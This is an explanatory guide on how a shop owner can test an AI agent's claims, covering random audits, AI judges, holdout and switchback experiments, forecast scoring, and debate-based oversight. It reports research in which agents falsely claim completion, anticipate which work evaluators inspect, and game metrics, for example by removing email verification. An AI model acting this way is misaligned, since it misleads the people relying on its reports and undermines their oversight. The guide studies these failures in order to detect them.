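Planted tests fail if the agent recognises them. A fake invoice from an unknown supplier for exactly $100 may look like a test, and the agent might treat it more carefully than a real one. The owner should copy the style of real invoices and keep her notes about the test where the agent can't read them. She also has to limit the harm if the agent misses the problem, for example by giving her own second bank account as the supplier's new account, so that a mistaken payment comes back to her.

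### Auditing a random sample

Planted errors show how the agent handles problems the owner has thought of. To find others, she can choose some of its ordinary reports at random and check each one thoroughly. If a share q of the reports is false, the chance that n random audits find at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 5% of a system's reports are false, an auditor who checks 20 at random has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one false report. She needs to check 59 to raise that chance to 95%.

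| Share of reports that are false | Chance that 20 audits find at least one | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 14 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |

Auditing 59 of the week's 600 price changes at two minutes each takes about two hours, a tenth of the time needed to check them all. But if all 59 are correct, up to about 5% of the changes, or 30 of them, could still be wrong. That may be acceptable for prices but not for large payments, since a sample of 59 out of 600 has only about a 10% chance of including any particular one. She should check every large payment and use random audits for small, reversible actions.

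The formula works only if the agent can't predict which reports she will audit. If she always checks Monday's changes, an agent that has learned this could work carefully on Mondays and carelessly the rest of the week, and she would find nothing however many Mondays she checked. If the agent can predict half of her 20 audits and avoids false reports in those, only the other ten can catch one, and her chance of finding a false report falls from 64% to 40%.

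This can happen without a plan to deceive, because an agent may simply have had more practice at the kind of work that people check. But some agents consider what their evaluators will look at. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and took that into account. The owner should wait until the agent has submitted all its reports, then use dice or a random number generator to choose which ones to check. She shouldn't put the audit in a calendar the agent can read, or let the agent suggest which examples to examine.

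When she finds a false report, she should look for others with the same cause. If the agent misread one price from a supplier's new list, she will learn more by checking a few more products from that list than by checking another random sample.

### AI judges that read the transcript

Many companies avoid this work by asking a second AI model to read the agent's transcript and decide whether it completed the task. Advani tested five models as judges on the customer-service runs, with five different prompts. A judge's score was how often it rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. No judge scored above 0.65, even when Advani supplied the full specification of what the agent should have done.

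The judges seem to have given higher scores for confident language. In three of the models, messages that declared success scored 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for completion (on a scale from 0 to 1) than messages that admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. Such a judge is therefore more likely to pass an agent that writes "your refund has been processed" than one that admits it couldn't issue the refund.

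The AppWorld result is harder to interpret. The judges saw a list of the agent's calls to other programs, with no closing message, and the best score was 0.54. But Advani asked whether the agent had completed the task, then compared the answers for false successes and honest failures. A perfect judge would answer no in both cases and score about 0.5, so 0.54 doesn't show that the judges failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores of 0.27 to 0.37 are more worrying, because it rated false successes as more complete than honest failures. According to Advani, judges took long and complicated activity as a sign of finished work, even if the agent had only read data.

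Simple statistical detectors trained on the wording of past runs did better. When software flagged the most suspicious 10% of customer-service runs for a person to review, the detector found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. Half of the detector's alarms were false, and it performed much worse when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style also made it misclassify 10 of 50 cases. The detector can help a company decide which runs to check first, but a person still has to check them.

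A judge should do better if it examines the result instead of the agent's account. *StateAct* (2026) describes a checker that receives only the original task and access to the computer, not the agent's messages or plan. It must find the requested file itself, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. When Bai and colleagues showed a new judge only the final images of the robot's workspace, it recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The judge's usefulness also depends on how often it would reject true claims. For the shop, a second model could compare the product list with the suppliers' price lists without seeing the pricing agent's summary.

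### When the measure of success is hidden

Park and Choi tested whether a better judge can make up for missing evidence. Their agent tried to improve a signup page by repeatedly proposing changes, which went live if an evaluator accepted them. The evaluator was the agent itself, a stronger AI model acting as judge, or the outside count of simulated signups. The judge was instructed to reject changes that lacked evidence. It could read the whole page, the proposed change and its own earlier decisions, but it couldn't see the signups.

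In a comparison task, success was visible because the page had to meet five listed requirements, such as having an email field and between 40 and 80 words of text. The table shows the share of accepted changes that brought no improvement.

| Evaluator | Success measure hidden | Success measure visible |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| AI judge | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Outside measure | 0, by definition | 0, by definition |

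The outside measure scores 0 automatically, because it accepts only changes that improve the result. The agent's self-evaluation failed in both tasks, even when the agent could have checked the requirements. With the measure hidden, the agent claimed an improvement in every cycle. The judge succeeded only when the page itself contained the answer. In one cycle with the measure hidden, the judge accepted a new banner and a list of benefits as a sensible change, and signups fell by 23. The judge also rejected three of eight real improvements, so making it stricter wouldn't have solved the problem.

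The experiment was small. Park and Choi ran each evaluator three times for six cycles, and the 0.44 rate comes from four of the nine changes the judge accepted. Even if those nine had been independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 79%. All the runs used one agent model, and the researchers chose how the simulated visitors responded to each page feature, so another simulation could give quite different rates.

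They also changed their definition of false progress after drafting the plan. The draft counted only changes that left signups exactly the same. By that definition, all three evaluators would have scored 0 on the hidden measure, because the bad changes had reduced signups. Including harmful changes makes sense, but the main result doesn't use a definition they had fixed in advance.

The outside measure also produced a questionable result. When the agent removed the step in which users verify their email address, simulated signups rose, so the change passed on that measure. The judge reasonably objected that the site would merely collect more unverified accounts. Similarly, an owner who checks only whether the agent pays invoices on time could approve prompt payments to a forger.

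### Reading the model's internal activity

Xu and colleagues tried to detect false reports from the numbers a model computes internally while it works. They recorded these numbers at the start of a task, during the last few steps and at the final report, then used them to train a simple classifier to estimate the probability that the report falsely claimed completion. The training data included both impossible tasks and similar ones the agent could complete.

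On tasks held back from training, the detector caught 83% to 88% of false reports, depending on the model, and 73% to 78% of its alarms were correct. But nearly a third of the reports were false, partly because the researchers had collected extra examples of the rarer kind. If only 5% of an agent's reports were false, only about one in four of the detector's alarms would be correct.

The detector can also miss blatant cases. One agent had to find the final ingredient of a puzzle in a presentation that contained only random text. The agent answered "Philosopher's Stone", and the detector put the risk of a false report at under 0.1%. When the researchers left web research tasks out of the training data, the detector did no better than chance on them for one of the three models, though a few labelled examples improved it considerably.

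This is still a research method. It requires access to the model's internal activity, so Xu and colleagues used open models that they could run themselves. An owner who rents a commercial model normally can't see that activity, although the provider could use such a detector for her.

The same experiments also tested changing the model's instructions, which needs no special access. On impossible tasks, one model falsely claimed completion in 81% of its reports when it was told not to give up. When it was told to report truthfully what it could verify and to disclose any substitute source, the rate fell to 33%. For another model, the rate fell from 58% to 38%. The shop owner can easily add such an instruction, but if her agent behaved like these models, it would still falsely claim success in about a third of the tasks it couldn't complete.

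## How to test whether the system caused the result it claims

The shop owner can confirm from her product list that the agent changed the prices, and from her bank statement that sales then rose by 12%. To test the agent's claim that its changes caused the rise, she has to estimate what the shop would have sold without them.

### Other explanations for the rise

Some of the rise may be due to Christmas. The owner can allow for that by comparing November with the previous November, but a lot else may have changed in a year.

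The shop's sales may also have been growing already. At 3% a month, they would rise 12.6% in four months (1.03⁴ ≈ 1.126), so an agent that compares May with January could report a 12% increase even if it had no effect.

People also tend to ask for help when things are going badly. Suppose the shop takes $5,000 in an average week, and the owner lets the agent change prices after a bad week of $4,460. If the next week is average, sales will have risen by 12%. A very bad week is usually due partly to bad luck, which seldom repeats, so the next week tends to be better. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

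Finally, the agent can choose what to report. It might check total sales, orders, sales per visitor and other measures, then report only the one that rose most. If it checks ten unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of an impressive rise by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show such a rise (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A shop's measures tend to move together, so the real chance is lower, but usually still above 5%.

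Even real gains can look large or small depending on the measure. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports on MIT and Wharton research covering over 100,000 developers. Agents that write code alongside a programmer increased lines of code by 741%, proposed changes by 65% and software releases by 20%.

Chance can also produce an apparent gain, even when nobody picked the measure to make the system look good. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. Timing the same code again helps a programmer rule out chance, but the shop owner can't repeat the same November with different prices.

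### Leaving part of the work alone

She can, however, compare two groups of customers in the same November. A holdout is a randomly chosen part of the work that the agent leaves alone. Suppose the agent has rewritten the shop's product pages and claims that 5.6% of visitors now buy something instead of 5.0%, which is a rise of 12%. The test has five steps:

1. The owner writes down what she will count, how many visitors she needs and when she will stop.
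2. Software that the agent can't control assigns each new visitor at random to the old pages or the new ones. Returning visitors see the version they saw before.
3. The agent leaves the old pages alone and doesn't learn which visitors see them.
4. After the planned number of visitors, the owner counts each group's orders in the payment records.
5. She compares the two purchase rates and calculates how large a gap chance alone could produce.

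Christmas, earlier growth and recovery from a bad week affect both groups alike, so they can't explain a gap between them. Writing down the measure in advance prevents the agent from later choosing whichever one makes its result look best. The gap also drifts by chance, so an owner who checks every evening and stops when the result is good will often find an effect that doesn't exist.

The usual formula for the number of visitors in each group is

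n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average purchase rate and d is the difference she wants to detect. Here p is 0.053 and d is 0.006, so she needs

16 × 0.053 × 0.947 / 0.006² ≈ 22,300

visitors per group. With that many, she has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference (5% significance).

The 16 comes from these two percentages. With n visitors per group, chance makes the gap vary with a standard deviation of √(2p(1 − p)/n). To be significant at 5%, the gap must exceed 1.96 standard deviations. For the gap to have an 80% chance of exceeding that, the true difference d must be 0.84 standard deviations larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting d to 2.8 standard deviations and solving for n gives a factor of 2 × 2.8², or 15.7, which people round to 16.

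If the shop has 1,000 visitors a week, the test takes most of a year:

| Purchase rate, old and new pages | Relative rise | Visitors per group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0% and 5.3% | 6% | 87,000 | More than three years |
| 5.0% and 5.6% | 12% | 22,300 | 45 weeks |
| 5.0% and 7.5% | 50% | 1,500 | 3 weeks |

A shorter test would be less likely to detect the agent's effect and could also mislead her. After four weeks, with 2,000 visitors in each group, a gap would have to be at least about 1.4 percentage points to be statistically significant. The true effect is 0.6 points, so any significant rise she found would be more than twice what the agent had caused.

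If the new pages work, the holdout also loses sales, because the 22,300 visitors who see the old pages place about 130 fewer orders than they would have on the new ones. Testing sales in dollars instead of orders usually takes even more visitors, because order values vary widely, from a wooden spoon to a $400 set of pans.

### What a small shop can do

Splitting visitors suits product pages better than prices, because customers would resent paying more than someone else for the same pan. To test prices, the owner can switch the agent's changes on and off for the whole shop, using a random number generator to choose which weeks they are on. Researchers call this a switchback experiment. According to *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025), experiments of this kind began almost two centuries ago with attempts to improve crop yields.

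Effects can carry over from one week to the next. If the agent cuts the price of baking tins, customers may stock up and buy fewer the week after, when the old prices are back. This makes the agent look better than it is. An advertisement can make the agent look worse than it is if someone sees it in an "on" week and buys in an "off" week. Longer periods leave more time for earlier effects to fade but allow fewer switches, a trade-off that *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) calls central to these experiments. The owner could also leave the first few days of each period out of the comparison.

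Having many orders doesn't make up for having few switches. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out that these experiments can produce many observations but few independent assignments. If she runs the test for four weeks and uses the agent's prices in two of them, there are only six ways to choose those two weeks. Even if the prices made no difference, the agent would get the two best weeks one time in six, so no result could be convincing. With twelve weeks, there are 924 ways to choose six, so a clear result is possible.

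Switching doesn't bring in more customers, though, and the shop gets about 600 orders in twelve weeks. Chance alone makes the difference between two sets of 300 vary by about 8%, so she could reliably detect a rise only if it were about 23% or more. Holidays and weather would raise that minimum.

She can get more assignments by giving each product its own random schedule. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) recommends running the experiment on several units where possible and combining the results to increase precision. But products in a shop compete. Suppose two frying pans each sell 100 a month, and a price cut on one takes six sales from the other. The first now sells 106 and the second 94, a gap of almost 13%, even though the shop sells the same number of pans as before.

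The owner could instead test only for a large effect. Splitting visitors for about two weeks would show whether the new pages had cut purchases in half, which is worth knowing before she leaves them up. Or she could measure something more common than purchases, such as how many visitors put something in their basket. If 20% do, detecting a 12% rise takes about 4,600 visitors per group, or nine weeks. However, more baskets may not mean more sales, just as a 741% increase in code didn't produce an equal increase in finished software.

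She can also leave the claim unresolved. If the agent saves her five hours a week and sales haven't visibly dropped, that may be reason enough to keep using it, whether it raised sales by 12%, 3% or not at all.

### Predictions recorded in advance

Another inexpensive option is to have the agent predict results before anyone knows them and to save the predictions where it can't edit them. If each prediction is a probability, the owner can use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

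Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of predictions, pᵢ is the stated probability, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Suppose that each Monday the agent states the probability that the week's sales will exceed $4,500:

| Week | Stated probability | Did sales exceed $4,500? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
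| 2 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 3 | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| 4 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |

The agent's average score is 0.175, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. But someone who knew only that sales pass $4,500 about three weeks in four could have said 75% every time and scored 0.1875, which is almost as good. Four predictions are also far too few to distinguish skill from luck.

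Exaggerating worsens the score in the long run. If the true chance is 70%, an agent that predicts 70% averages 0.21, and one that predicts 100% averages 0.30.

A good score shows that the agent can forecast sales, but not that it causes them. In late November, it could predict with 95% confidence that next week's sales will beat this week's. A correct prediction scores 0.0025, even if customers were buying Christmas presents and would have bought them at the old prices. An agent that controls the advertising budget can also push sales past its predicted figure by overspending on Sunday night.

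A prediction is relevant to causation only if it compares groups, for example that more visitors will buy in the group that sees the new pages than in the holdout. The random assignment then tests the causal claim, and the score shows how well the agent predicted the result.

### Why the operator's impression is not a test

After months of working with the agent, the owner may feel she can tell whether it helps. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested such impressions among programmers. Sixteen developers listed real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each one. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each.

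The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were even further off. Economists predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

The developers were quite good at predicting how long individual tasks would take, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they were wrong about whether AI shortened those tasks. As with the agent's sales forecasts, predicting an outcome didn't mean knowing its cause.

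It is unclear why the developers misjudged the effect. When they could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing the results. Some said the work took less effort, and easier work may feel faster. The trial was small, and the developers knew their large, mature projects very well. Becker and colleagues warn against assuming the same slowdown with unfamiliar code or newer tools.

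METR, which ran the trial, started a second one in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, it reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both results are compatible with no effect.

METR thinks AI probably was speeding developers up by then, but considers the data only very weak evidence of how much, because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The shop owner would spoil her own test in the same way if she turned the agent back on during an "off" week because she was busy.

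Self-reported gains have grown. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But the median respondent said AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also looked into the claims of seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public work by only two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

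In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR itself estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

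These figures measure different things, since faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same factor. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the staff estimates as very weak evidence, both for this reason and because people had put little effort into their answers. Outsiders can't fully check METR's figure either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

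### Claims of prevented harm

Suppose the agent reports, "I stopped three frauds this week." If it is right, the owner lost no money, and her bank statement looks the same as it would have without any fraud attempts. The blocked orders may have come from genuine customers, or the card company might have refused them anyway.

If there are only three cases, she can ask the card company whether each card was stolen. If the agent blocks 60 orders in three months, she can have someone who hasn't seen the agent's reasons recheck 20 of them at random. If five of the 20 are fraudulent, the best estimate is 15 frauds among the 60, though anything from about 7 to 28 is plausible. That estimate would mean the agent turned away about 45 legitimate orders.

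Blocking a fraudulent order prevents a loss only if the order would otherwise have gone through. If the card company would have refused four of the five frauds in the sample, the agent prevented only one loss. The owner should also check some of the orders the agent let through, because an agent that stops three frauds and misses ten could make the same report as one that stops three and misses none. Complaints about stolen cards can take weeks to arrive, so she can't do this straight away.

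The most direct test is to let a random tenth of the blocked orders through and see what happens. This may be acceptable for a $30 order, where she could lose only a set of spoons and perhaps a fee. It is unacceptable when the harm would be large or irreversible, or would fall on someone else. She shouldn't test the agent's warnings by sending $5,000 to a bank account it has flagged, or by selling a pressure cooker it says has a faulty valve. She can instead hold the payment or product and have someone independent inspect it. She can also test the agent with invented cases that can't hurt anyone.

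### Claims beyond the operator's expertise

All these methods work only if the owner can recognise a correct answer once she has the evidence. She may not be able to do this in advertising, for example when the agent says that its new audience costs less per sale.

Scalable oversight is the general problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers use the term consultancy for an arrangement in which one model argues for an answer and a less knowledgeable judge can only question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the judge's position. The shop owner is in that position too. In earlier experiments with human judges, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

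In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and try to expose the flaws in each other's arguments. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. In the shop, one model might argue that the new audience is cheaper. The other could reply that the attribution window grew from seven days to 28 in the same week, so the platform now credits more sales to each advertisement. The owner can check this in the settings, even if she would never have thought to look there herself.

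Experiments with human and AI judges have found debate more accurate than consultancy when the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. But some judges may have known the right answer before the debate began. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) therefore compared judges' accuracy before and after. People became more accurate after a debate but not after consultancy, where their accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%.

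Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the fall was not statistically significant. An owner who lets a model judge the debate for her may therefore gain no accuracy, or even lose some.

Other formats can work better than debate between opponents. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), having models work together to resolve their disagreement beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions with AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), however, cites research on four games in which debate did best among the methods tested for a given gap in ability. All the methods became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

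Prover-verifier training is meant to make a model's answers easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), a "helpful" prover learns to write convincing, correct solutions to problems, and a "sneaky" prover learns to write convincing solutions with subtle errors. A verifier model learns to tell the correct solutions from the flawed ones. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find errors that fooled the verifier. But according to the paper, its tests were far from complete, and there is no simple way to find out whether a verifier can withstand every sneaky prover.

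Training a model to write checkable solutions can also make it less accurate, an effect known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to translate its solution into a form that is easier to check. In the experiments, this improved legibility without reducing accuracy, but the improvement was qualitative, and the paper leaves studies with human readers to future work. These methods are mainly for developers, since a shop owner can't retrain a commercial model.

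Debate and prover-verifier training both assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it, which is often true. Finding a mistake in 600 prices is tedious, but once someone points to a pan that costs $30 and sells for $20, anyone can see that the price is wrong. The assumption is doubtful if the judge can't follow the decisive objection, or if both models share a mistaken belief and so neither objects to it. It fails when the decisive evidence doesn't exist. If the owner changed every price in November and kept no holdout, two models can't settle the question of the 12%, however long they debate.

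The owner can still borrow from debate by asking a different model for the best case that the claim is false, and for a record she could open to check each objection. She should then rely on those records, even if one of the models argues more persuasively.

### Claims that no test reaches

The agent might also write that its friendly email in March stopped the enamelware supplier from dropping the shop. The owner can't test this with a holdout, because it happened only once, with one supplier. Asking the supplier might help, but he may not know what he would have done without the email. Other claims are even harder to test, for example that the shop would have closed without the agent, or that the agent has always put the owner's interests first.

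An agent could make these claims just as easily if they were false, so the fact that it makes them gives the owner no reason to be more confident that they are true. They may still be true, and she needn't trust the agent less for making them.

She should leave unverified claims out of her decision on access. The benefit in the break-even rule is the time that each payment saves her, and neither the supplier's supposed change of heart nor the untested 12% adds to it. If wider access looks worthwhile only when she includes such claims, she should refuse the request or grant only part of it.
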